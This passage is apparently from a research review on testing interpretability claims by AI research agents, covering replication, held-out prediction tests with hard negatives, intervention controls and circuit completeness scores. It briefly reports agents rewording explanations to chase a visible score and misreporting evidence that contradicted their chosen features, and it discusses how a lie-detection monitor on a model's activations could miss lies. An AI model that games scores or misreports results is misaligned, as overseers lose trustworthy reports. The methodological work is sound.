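| Acronyms | -0.18 | 0.16 | -0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Object colours | -0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Box tracking | -0.24 | 0.17 | -0.13 | -0.09 | 0.38 |

The agent's groups scored better than random but usually worse than the experts', and the scores varied a lot between runs. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the agent's best run scored 0.12, while the baseline's best scored 0.21, the same as the experts. Someone could use the score to choose among runs, although picking the best of many also favors runs that scored well by chance.

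The correlation is positive on four tasks and close to zero for IOI in Pythia-160M. That doesn't necessarily count against the swap test, because the published groups may be the problem. Four of them contain only one head each, including the doubtful previous-token head, so there is little grouping to compare against.

A more basic limitation is that the test scores only how heads are grouped, not how the groups are described. An agent could group the Name Movers together, claim that they detect punctuation, and get full marks. Two heads that do nothing on the task would also look interchangeable, whatever they do elsewhere. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept, and it covers only attention heads.

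### What independence requires

For a replication to count as independent evidence, the second investigator should start from the question, not from the first investigator's answer. For the Portuguese feature, the second investigator should receive the model, the SAE and the feature's number, but not the label, the report or the logs. The wording of the request also matters. In Bertran and colleagues' study, asking agents to find support for a hypothesis had a larger effect than telling them it was plausible or implausible. "Find out when this feature is active" is therefore a better instruction than "confirm that this feature represents Portuguese".

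The second agent should run on a model from a different family to reduce the risk of repeating the first model's habits, though different families can share errors. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), a study of data analysis by six language models, recommends using models from at least two providers and running each many times.

The replicating investigator should write its own code and choose its own data, since a bug or a narrow set of sentences would otherwise carry over. A less obvious risk is that both investigators use the same software library. Mahale found that one of seven search methods in a published library crashed every time on the library's own standard task. A silent error in the same library would be harder to notice than a crash and could lead two investigators to the same wrong circuit.

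Finally, the target should be unpublished, so that neither agent can recall the answer. This also means there is no published result to check the two reports against. If they disagree, someone has to trace the disagreement to a particular choice of data or method and run an experiment that distinguishes between the two claims.

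## Predictions on inputs the agent has not seen

An experiment can decide between two labels if they lead to different predictions. A single label can also be tested by its predictions, since someone who has read only the label should be able to say which new texts will activate the feature.

The agent first hands over its explanation and can't change it afterwards. Another person or program then draws new inputs, preferably after the handover, so that the agent can't have fitted its explanation to them. Next, a person or a judge model (a language model that scores another model's output) reads the explanation and predicts the activation on each input. Finally, the tester runs the inputs through the model being studied and compares the real activations with the predictions. If the agent sees the score and revises its explanation, those inputs no longer count as unseen, so the revised version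 must be tested on new ones.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In OpenAI's 2023 project, GPT-4 read each explanation and guessed how active the neuron would be on every token of a passage. OpenAI then scored the explanation by how well these simulated activations correlated with the real ones. This method, called simulation scoring, is demanding because the model has to predict the strength of the response at each token.

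Two easier tests are now common. In detection, the judge reads a whole passage and decides whether it activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are highlighted, and the judge decides whether those tokens activate the feature. Fuzzing can expose a label that fits the right passages but the wrong tokens. If the supposed Portuguese feature is active only on words with "ã", a judge who relies on the label will answer most detection items correctly but will be wrong when the highlighted word is "bola". Delphi, an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI, runs both tests, and many researchers use it to label SAE features.

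### The choice of negatives

Suppose a feature responds to almost anything to do with Portugal, and most strongly to text in Portuguese. An agent labels it "Portuguese text". A tester tries the label on three sets of passages, with these invented results:

| Test passages | Predicted active, and active | Predicted active, but inactive | Predicted inactive, but active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
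| 50 Portuguese, 50 random English | 45 | 5 | 1 | 90% | 98% |
| 50 Portuguese, 50 English about Portugal | 45 | 5 | 35 | 90% | 56% |
| The 50 that activate the feature most, all Portuguese | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Precision is the share of passages predicted active that are active. Recall is the share of active passages that the judge predicted would be active. The label looks excellent when tested against random English, because random English is rarely about Portugal. When the test uses English travel guides and Lisbon football news instead, the judge misses 35 of the 80 active passages. The two tests use the same label and feature, and differ only in their negatives (the passages on which the label implies no activity).

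The last row shows why a test on top-activating passages alone is nearly worthless. The English passages activate the feature too weakly to reach the top 50, so the test can't count them as misses. Every passage in the set is active, so false alarms are also impossible, and even the label "text" would score 100%.

A test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages overstates the precision a label would have as a filter, because most features are inactive most of the time. If a judge using the label correctly flags 90% of active passages and wrongly flags 5% of inactive ones, precision in the balanced test is about 95%. But if only one passage in 1,000 activates the feature, then among 100,000 passages the judge would flag 90 of the 100 active ones and 4,995 inactive ones, and precision would be under 2%.

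### Experts who scored below the software

Parkhamchuk and Payne found in a manual check that 38% of Delphi's explanations failed, and they built their agent to fix those failures. Besides steering the model, the agent could write sentences that should activate a feature, sentences that should not, matched pairs that differed in one element, and sentences meant to disprove its own hypothesis. For a feature about recorded evidence, it tried sentences about music videos to see whether the word "video" alone activated the feature.

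The comparison covered three sets of explanations for 27 features of Gemma-2-2B. The agent wrote one set, Delphi wrote another, and human interpretability researchers wrote the third after testing prompts and steering with the features. The third score, the embedding score, uses numerical representations of the explanation and the texts and doesn't need a judge to apply the explanation.

| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
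|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The post's summary compares the experts' detection score (58%) with the averages for the other two (82% and 84%). Using the experts' own average makes the gap smaller, but it is still at least 14 points.

Some individual cases make it hard to believe that the experts' explanations were simply worse. One expert wrote that a feature is active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. For another feature, the expert's account of grammatical words in nonstandard uses scored 30.5%, worse than guessing, although it had held up in manual tests. A third expert recognized that a feature predicts a next word related to applications, but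 this explanation scored 55%, while a Delphi explanation that described only the input scored 85.5%.

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the scores have a ceiling because many SAE features have no clean one-sentence description. There is some support for this, though from only ten features. The best explanation averaged 91.6% on the five features where a single token accounted for at least half of the total activation, and 76.7% on the five where no token accounted for even a tenth. But a ceiling doesn't explain why the experts scored so far below it. They nearly matched the software on the embedding score, and almost all of the gap came from the two tests in which a judge model had to apply the explanation.

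That suggests the judge was the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, both wrote the automatic explanations and did the scoring, and it seems to have had trouble with qualifications. The experts included qualifications because they looked at weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total and are much noisier than the top ones. A fairer comparison would give the same explanations to a stronger judge, or to people. It would also need someone other than the researchers to decide which explanations were better, since the experts wrote theirs to meet Parkhamchuk and Payne's criteria.

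The agent could see its score while it worked, and this affected what it did. On one feature it tested four theories, then spent 45 attempts rewording its explanation to gain 2%. It rarely used steering, which didn't raise the score, even though steering was the tool for identifying the features that were mainly about the model's next word, about 15% of the total. A simple script beat both the agent and Delphi by trying several explanation strategies and keeping whichever scored highest.

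A high detection score shows that a judge can use the label to sort the test passages. Detection scores work reasonably well for discarding bad labels in bulk, but poorly for ranking good ones. If a detailed explanation scores low, a reviewer should examine the individual errors before rejecting it.

### An agent that writes its own test

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent writes 12 matched negatives for each hypothesis to make the test harder. The system combines detection and fuzzing with five other measures, including how surprising the text is under the explanation and how far apart the two groups' activations are. If two different explanations do about equally well, the system reports both, as it did for a feature that might have represented either code and equations or the language of medical research.

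With only twelve sentences, a label that gets 11 right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100% (95% confidence interval). The agent also writes the sentences for the hypothesis it is testing, so a label can score well because the negative examples were easy.

The win rates of 64% to 83% over single-pass labels are weaker evidence for the refined labels than they appear. The system produced up to four refined versions of each label and counted a win if any of them ranked above the original. If all five labels were equally good, a random ranking would still put a refined version first 80% of the time. The refined versions resemble one another, which would lower that figure somewhat, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that most improvements appeared in the first round or two, when there were fewer candidates. A fair test would still require choosing one refined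 label in advance and comparing it with the original on sentences that neither label had influenced.

The system's search for new features used easier negatives. Its features for languages, code, mathematics and harmful content were all significantly more active on matching text than on random controls. This test, the same as in the first row of the Portuguese table, rules out features unrelated to the topic, but a feature for Romance languages would still pass as a feature for Portuguese.

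### Does a neuron have one main job?

Researchers moved from neurons to SAEs because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Goodfire published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that most of this apparent mixing was a misreading. His evidence included a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counted the positive and negative directions of each neuron's activation, called poles, separately. According to the audit's estimates, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

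To get such a figure, the auditor has to collect text that activates a pole, group the activations into jobs, and decide whether one job dominates. Cammarata acknowledges that the result depends on the minimum activation strength counted and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also activates more weakly on other voyages and steam engines. The tool that judged context could also split a job by mistake. It used only the preceding text, so it listed some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated when the neuron was detecting that "boat" came next. When Cammarata examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, he put the share of neurons that were not arbitrary mixtures at about 97%.

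Many readers compared the 90% with OpenAI's 2023 project, which Cammarata had started and which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that this is not a like-for-like comparison. Both the models and the tests differ. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, the model from 2023, and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, but the tests still differ, because OpenAI had asked whether a judge could simulate a neuron from its explanation, while Cammarata judged whether its activations have one main meaning.

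The difference between explaining a neuron's responses afterward and predicting them is central to the dispute over single-meaning neurons. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. One of those examples shows why. A neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Looking back, an auditor can follow the chain and call it one job with offshoots. But nobody who had only the label "iy" would have predicted that the neuron responds to "do it yourself", in which "i" and "y" are never adjacent.

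A broad label can also be right. An image model had a neuron that was active on both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers long cited it as proof that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata relabelled it as a detector of V shapes. That label also fits its responses to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes lower its activation. In a language model, he found a neuron active on "pr" and, apparently at random, on strings of encoded web addresses. When he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words. An auditor who stops looking too early will call some neurons mixed when they aren't. But with enough searching, an auditor can nearly always find a concept broad enough to cover the examples. Predictions on new inputs can help distinguish a real common factor from a label stretched to fit.

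Cammarata answers that little depends on the exact percentage. He thinks the reason several things share a neuron matters more, and he says he kept a rough number because early reviewers felt unanchored without one. This is a fair defence of the essay's general argument, but it means the 90% is unsuitable as an acceptance rate for neuron labels.

### The technical paper and its critics

The essay promised a companion paper, which Goodfire published on 10 November 2026. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so their results can't confirm the estimate for Qwen3-32B. They also replaced "one main job" with something easier to measure. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activations into modes by these connections. Most neurons had a single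 mode or one that accounted for nearly all the causal effect. This partly answers the objection about looseness, because the grouping no longer depends only on whether the texts seem related.

Research agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection:** A judge model predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage with 95% accuracy against random text.
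- **Simulation:** They ablated the neuron, substituted the activations that a judge had predicted from the description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. In the range of strong activations, it repaired 73% of what was repairable.
- **Synthesis:** From the description, a model wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

These are real predictions and much better evidence than the audit. However, the 95% comes from easy negatives. To show that the label "Colorado" is precise, a test would have to distinguish a neuron for the state from one for Utah or for ski resorts. Synthesis has a similar gap, because it can show that a description includes something that drives the neuron even when the description misses half of the neuron's other triggers.

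The focus on strong activations rests on another result, in which Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers and its loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are) rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that this came from one model and ran a similar test on 23 open models. To stay within the same 2.9% limit, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons per token and the largest had to keep 21.5%. The share fell with size, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. If other models depend more on weak activations, descriptions that work only for strong ones will explain less of what those models do.

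The source of the test passages also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire publications, testingthewaters (2026) notes that researchers took up interpretability partly to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity well on ordinary text may fail in those situations, so a safety team would need to draw some of its test inputs from them.

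### What a correct prediction leaves out

As with the neuron labels that Huang and colleagues tested, a label can pass a test that includes hard negatives even if the model doesn't use the feature. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system offers steering as an optional check but doesn't use it to rank explanations by default, so a label can rank first without any causal evidence.

A neuron can also have a clear effect that its label doesn't mention. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that few neurons add two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once (about 1% of sampled cases or fewer), which supports Cammarata's general view. But one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the output towards "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing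 automatic description of when this neuron is active doesn't mention John. A judge could use such a description to predict every activation correctly and still not know which word the neuron makes more likely.

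## Causal interventions held back from the agent

Someone has to change the neuron and see how the output changes to find out whether the neuron pushes it towards "John". An agent can do this itself by patching, ablating or steering, though agents don't always do so. Even when an agent does, its interventions are weak evidence for its claim, because it has usually seen many results before choosing which component, prompts and metric to report.

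*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes exploratory from confirmatory patching. In exploratory patching, a researcher typically sweeps through the model one component at a time to find which ones matter. In confirmatory patching, the researcher tests an existing hypothesis, often by patching many components at once. An agent that runs a sweep and reports the largest effect has only done exploratory patching, even if it presents the result as confirmation.

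### Ten lucky components

Suppose an agent tests 200 components that play no role in the task, and calls a component important if its effect is significant at the 5% level. On average, 200 × 0.05 = 10 components pass by chance. If someone then tests those ten on new prompts, each again has a 5% chance of passing, so 0.5 pass on average, and about 60% of the time none do.

The fresh test also discards some real components. Suppose the model has five more components that matter, and that each test detects them 80% of the time. The sweep then flags four real components and ten inert ones, so 71% of the agent's list is inert. After the fresh test, about 3.2 real components and 0.5 inert ones remain. The inert share falls to 14%, but the two tests together miss nearly two of the five real components.

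A reviewer could instead correct for the number of tests, for example by requiring significance at 0.05/200 = 0.00025, but only if they know how many tests the agent ran. An agent that also tried four sets of prompts and three metrics has run 2,400 tests, and about 120 of them will look significant by luck. If the agent submits a single claim and it is false, it has a 5% chance of passing a fresh test, however many attempts came before it.

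When the agent's output is a long list, a reviewer may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong items on the list. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies a 10% limit to a list of 129 SAE features. About 13 of them could be wrong, and the method doesn't identify which. Because the method tests features against labelled data, an intervention is still needed to show what each one does.

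Selection also exaggerates effects. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) reports that erasing a direction in Llama-3.2-1B had a small effect of +0.0018 on the questions reserved for settling the design, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. On the test questions, the estimate was -0.0006 and the interval included zero.

An agent can report false positives without being dishonest. If it tests 200 inert components at the 5% significance level, about ten will pass by chance. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence about honesty. In two case studies, reviewers read the agents' raw model calls and code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents also dropped their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative results.

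### A protocol for the test

A held-out intervention test could have six steps:

1. The agent submits its claim in writing and can't change it afterwards. The claim names the component, the intervention and the metric, predicts the direction and size of the effect, and states what should stay the same.
2. The agent's builders count every hypothesis, prompt set and metric in its log, including the ones it abandoned, and attach the count.
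3. Another person or agent writes new prompts, chooses interventions that the first agent hasn't run, and writes the code for them.
4. This tester adds controls, such as random components, random directions of the same length, and directions computed from shuffled labels.
5. Before running anything, the tester writes down which results would count as failure.
6. The tester runs the test once and publishes all of it. If the claim fails, a revised version needs new prompts.

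For the Portuguese feature, the claim might be that steering with it makes the model answer at least 15 of 20 English instructions in Portuguese. The claim might also be that ablating the feature makes the correct next word at least 10% less likely in Portuguese text and changes nothing in Spanish text. The sizes matter because, with enough prompts, even a negligible effect becomes statistically significant.

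Human researchers have already run tests much like this. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied why language models sometimes write one wrong plus or minus sign in an otherwise correct long calculation. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the direction that represents the sign, and the pass marks. They froze these choices in version control and then scored 2,253 new cases. Of the 29 registered checks, 23 passed, and they reported the six that failed.

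In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting the sign direction flipped the sign in 13 of 14 held-out cases where the model had wrongly written a minus during integration by parts. Random directions and interventions at other layers had almost no effect. With only 14 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 66% to nearly 100%. The intervention also flipped correct minus signs, so it moves the model away from minus whether or not minus is wrong.

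The same intervention flipped almost nothing in Phi-4, a Microsoft model, although the sign appeared to be written just as late in the network. About 15 of Phi-4's layers write the sign redundantly. Agarwal and colleagues could have truthfully said that late layers write the sign in both models. Only predictions about an intervention's effects distinguished the two.

Stopping rules and lists of failures let readers see what would otherwise stay hidden. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) describes a stage that ended before its causal experiments because the model hadn't passed a behavioural screen, so that stage provides no evidence either way. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) includes a registry of negative results, one of which is an effect that appeared in 10 simulated worlds but did not hold up in 50.

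New code guards against inherited bugs, as it does in a replication. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found such a bug in an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small. An attention layer computes each head's output separately and then mixes the outputs. The program zeroed a slice of numbers after the mixing, so it removed part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. On a task of copying word sequences, its results barely correlated with those of a correct ablation (0.057), and the two methods had no heads in common among the five they ranked most important.

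### What the controls rule out

Ablating almost any part of a model does some damage, so ablating the agent's component must do more damage than ablating a random one. Huang chose the five most important heads on 100 sequences and tested them on another 100. Ablating them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen five.

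That shows the heads affect copying, but not that they are specifically for copying. Huang compared the damage to copying with the damage to arithmetic. The difference was larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and a larger rerun, planned in advance, gave p = 0.274. The five heads may be useful for many tasks. Four of them are in the first two layers, where damage could well affect almost any task.

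Patching random components can also have large effects. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, patching three random heads gave a score of about 0.4 in either direction, on a measure where patching the decisive positions gave about 1. Without this control, an agent that reported 0.4 for the heads it had identified would seem to have found a good part of the mechanism.

The usual control for a direction is a random direction of the same length, which rules out that any change of that size would have had the same effect. But a random direction usually doesn't correspond to anything the model represents, so it can be too weak a control. Eftekharizadeh's study is mainly about this problem.

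The study tested whether a model reuses the information that led to its answer when it explains that answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to pick that option, but their explanations rarely mentioned the cue. In Llama-3.2-3B, a direction in the activations predicted almost perfectly which option the expert had chosen. Erasing this direction shifted the model's explanation slightly towards the one it would have written with a different cue. In all three repeats, the shift was larger than when a random direction with typical geometry was erased.

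Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels recording which option each cue had named and used the same procedure to compute a direction from the scrambled data. Erasing this direction, which carries no information about the cue, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the apparent evidence had come from the procedure.

This is the idea behind variable-specific falsification. If a claim is that the model uses some variable, the tester builds a control that keeps as much of the procedure as possible but removes the identity of that variable, and credits only the excess. The share that the control reproduces is

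$$R = \frac{|\theta_0|}{|\theta|}$$

where $\theta$ is the effect of the real intervention and $\theta_0$ the effect of the control. Under Eftekharizadeh's failure rule, a claim fails unless the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for $R$ is below 0.5. The tester first checks that there is a real effect, since dividing by almost zero gives a meaningless ratio.

The same reasoning applies to patching. Copying activations from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained moved the output by 0.194. Copying them from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of that run's cue.

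Erasing a direction removes only the part of the activation that lies along it, so erasing two directions of equal length can change the activations by different amounts. One result in Llama-3.2-1B passed the whole test, but the real intervention changed the activations about three times as much as the shuffled control and about twelve times as much as the random one. Eftekharizadeh counted the result as a pass and reported the imbalance next to it, which is better than changing the rule after seeing the result.

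The 61% to 76% range comes from a single-author study of very small effects. The largest was 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue itself, and the scrambling also changed which options appeared together in the data. Shuffled labels may matter less where effects are large, but they are still worth including because the tester only has to rerun the same procedure. A claim that fails this test is "not established" by it, and the model may still use the variable by another route.

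### SAEScientist-Bench

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) is the clearest test of agents on interventions they couldn't rehearse. It gave agents 20 tasks, each of which named a concept, such as Portuguese, cats or tax filing. The agent had to find the single feature that best represented the concept in a dictionary of 131,072 features for Gemma-2-9B-IT. It could write its own texts and measure which features they activated, but it had no steering tool or internet access. Ten agent configurations, each a language model with the software that runs it, did every task three times.

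After an agent submitted a feature, the evaluators tested it on texts and instructions that they had frozen beforehand. For each task, eight texts expressed the concept, eight were close to it (such as English sentences about Portuguese) and four were unrelated. The benchmark has three scores:

- Rank compares how prominent the feature is on matching texts with how prominent an expert-chosen reference feature is. The reference feature gets 100.
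- Selectivity is $100\times\max(0,\,2\,\text{AUROC}-1)$. AUROC is the chance that a matching text activates the feature more than a control text does, with half credit for ties.
- Steering measures how strongly the concept appears in the model's answers to 20 instructions when the evaluators add the feature's direction. A judge model rates this from 0 to 4, and the score is the gain over no steering or over a random direction of the same length, whichever is higher, as a percentage of 4.

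| Features chosen by | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 50.27 |

The best agent on selectivity scored 92.91, about six points below the experts' 98.92, while the best agent on steering scored 31.47, little more than half the experts' 57.75. Agents that were good at finding features that detect a concept were much worse at finding features that make the model express it. Tan and colleagues conclude that high selectivity doesn't readily translate into an effective intervention.

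That conclusion is probably right overall, but the main example doesn't support it well. In one run of the Portuguese task, the ten agents settled on six features. Three scored between 84 and 89 on steering. The other three scored zero, but they had also scored below 50 on selectivity, so the text test alone would have been enough to reject them.

Some failures came from misreading results that the agent already had. Claude Opus 5 submitted a "Portuguese" feature that was more active on its own English test passage (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81). GLM-5.2 was looking for a clinical symptoms feature and chose one that was strongly active on a patient history without any symptoms, but it dismissed that activation as negligible in its report. On the cat task, however, Opus 5 tested its candidate on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", found that it detected the letters "cat",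 and rejected it.

The comparison probably favors the experts on selectivity, because their features had been checked on the same texts that the benchmark uses for scoring. The experts' steering scores aren't an upper limit. For property listings, their feature scored 39, while two features that agents chose scored 90 and 94.

Those two features also show a weakness of the steering score. They left 33% and 53% of the outputs broken or badly repetitive, but the benchmark records this damage separately and doesn't subtract it from the score. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rated every answer twice without being told which one was steered, but an answer in Portuguese to an English question makes that obvious. Tan and colleagues suggest adding human ratings and more judges. The random direction was also a weak baseline, since it never produced any of the target concept in the 13 tasks they analysed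 in more detail.

The overall score is a plain average of the other three, so it can hide differences that matter to a reviewer. On the Portuguese task, GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature with perfect selectivity and a steering score of 88.75, compared with 85 for the expert feature. Sol's feature scored only 64 overall, against the expert feature's 95, because it was less prominent among the thousands of features active on Portuguese text. A team would still choose Sol's feature to steer the model, but might choose the expert's to learn how the model normally represents Portuguese.

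### What a successful intervention leaves open

Suppose the Portuguese feature passes every test, so that steering works on new prompts and no control matches its effect. *Position* (Lin and Liu, May 2026) argues that concluding the model uses this feature to write Portuguese still requires further assumptions. Economists call these identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measured effect supports a particular causal claim. For patching, the paper lists three: the tested components cover all the routes to the behaviour, the patch doesn't switch on a normally dormant route, and the metric captures the behaviour that the claim is about.

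A small example shows how a dormant route can mislead. One direction in a model's activations has the value 2 on Portuguese text and 0 on English text, but no later layer uses it. A second direction would make the model write Portuguese if its value changed, but it stays at 0 on all ordinary text. An agent then patches along the diagonal between the two, copying the Portuguese value into an English run. This moves the English activation from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The model starts to write Portuguese because the second value is now 1, although it was 0 in both original runs.

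The agent would conclude that the diagonal direction carries the language, although the model normally uses neither of its two component directions for that purpose. The patch works every time, so new prompts wouldn't expose the mistake. Patching each component separately would reveal it, because neither has any effect alone. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) showed that patching along a direction can mislead researchers in this way.

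Backup components cause the opposite error. When someone ablates a Name Mover head in the IOI circuit, the backups take over, so the head seems less important than it is. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves more generally that the effect of patching several components together includes interactions that no test of single components can measure. For example, if either of two heads can do a job alone, ablating both may destroy the behaviour even though ablating just one changes nothing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that automatic circuit searches also handle backups poorly. A claim that a component is necessary should therefore include a prediction of what happens when the tester also removes its likely substitutes.

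An intervention can also put the model in a state it never reaches on its own. Setting a head's output to zero, as Huang did, gives later layers an input they never received in training, which may cause some of the damage. Replacing the output with its average, or with its value on another input, usually keeps the activations closer to normal. If a finding holds under zero-ablation but disappears under the other two, the tester should suspect that the unusual state produced it.

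The metric can also miss an effect. GPT-2 small got 0% of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy, even one that disrupted arithmetic. The log-probability of the right answer could still have fallen. Faithfulness scores partly measure whether all the routes are covered, but only for the prompts tested.

Lin and Liu want papers to say whether they make a causal claim, name the method that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one where possible, and explain what changes if an assumption fails. They read ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. They also report zero out of 30 from a larger audit, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have known what the main texts contained. A missing section also doesn't mean that researchers ignored the problem,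 since the IOI paper reported its own gaps. The proposal is still useful for agents, because it would be easy to require the list of assumptions in every report and then have the tester choose which one to challenge.

### When engineering is enough

Some researchers may reply that interpretability is engineering, and that an engineer wants an intervention that works and doesn't need to identify every causal route. Lin and Liu answer that their rule applies only to papers that use causal language, and that researchers who avoid it can describe what they did. This answer concedes much to the objection and leaves open which claims don't need the assumptions.

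The reply holds for claims about the intervention itself. "Adding this direction at this strength makes the model answer in Portuguese, with 5% of answers broken" is a causal claim, but the held-out test measures almost exactly what it states. The team gets its language switch even if the direction works through a dormant route, so practical usefulness may be a better standard here than a correct account of the mechanism. The claim covers only conditions like those in the test, so a different model version or a new kind of prompt requires a new test.

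It doesn't hold for claims about what the model does when nobody intervenes, or about what it can no longer do. If a team ablates a circuit for giving dangerous instructions and the model stops giving them, a backup might still restore the behaviour on prompts the team didn't try. Monitoring also depends on the assumptions. Suppose steering along some direction makes a model lie, so a team monitors that direction for signs of lying. If the steering works through a route that is normally dormant, activation along the direction will stay at zero when the model lies by its usual route, and the monitor will miss the lie.

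## Numerical thresholds for a complete explanation

Before relying on a circuit, for example to monitor a model for lies, a team needs to know how much of the behaviour the circuit explains. Researchers usually express this as a score, so a simple acceptance standard would be a minimum, such as 0.8 or 0.95. The meaning of that minimum depends on how the score is computed.

### Three criteria from the IOI circuit

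Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference between the right and wrong names, and let $F(C)$ be the same average after mean-ablating every head outside the circuit $C$.

A faithful circuit $C$ performs about as well as the model $M$, so the performance gap $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small. For IOI, the gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so researchers often say the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

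A faithful circuit can still miss half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits for the same job, and either one is enough. An agent that finds only one will get a perfect faithfulness score. Completeness exposes the omission by removing the same components $K$ from both the circuit and the model. For every choice of $K$ within the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

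should be small. If $K$ is the whole circuit that the agent found, nothing remains of the agent's circuit, but the model carries on with the other one.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as all the Name Movers, gave small scores. A greedy search, which built the subset $K$ one component at a time to maximize the score, reached 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference.

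Minimality means that a circuit has no unnecessary components. For each component $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other components such that removing $v$ in addition to $K$ clearly changes the circuit's performance. Every component in the IOI circuit met this criterion, but removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of the model's total.

Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, slightly better than the fuller circuit's. Testing random subsets revealed its incompleteness more easily, but the greedy search found similarly large scores for both circuits. A reviewer with only a faithfulness threshold would have accepted either circuit and had no reason to prefer the fuller one.

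### What an average of 0.8 can hide

The 87% figure treats a logit difference of zero as no performance at all. However, a fully ablated model may still prefer the right name slightly, and the circuit shouldn't get credit for that. The normalised score subtracts this baseline:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{circuit}-\text{fully ablated}}{\text{full model}-\text{fully ablated}}$$

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 3.3. Recovery is then $(3.3-0.5)/(4.0-0.5)=0.8$. Dividing 3.3 by 4.0 gives 0.825, which is close. If the ablated model had a logit difference of 2.0, recovery would be 0.65, but dividing 3.3 by 4.0 would still give 0.825.

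An average recovery of 0.8 is compatible with very different circuits. Here are three that would all get that score on 100 prompts:

| Circuit | Recovery on each prompt | Prompts with recovery between 0.7 and 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly weak everywhere | 0.8 on all 100 | 100 |
| Blind to one kind of prompt | 1.0 on 80, 0 on 20 | 80 |
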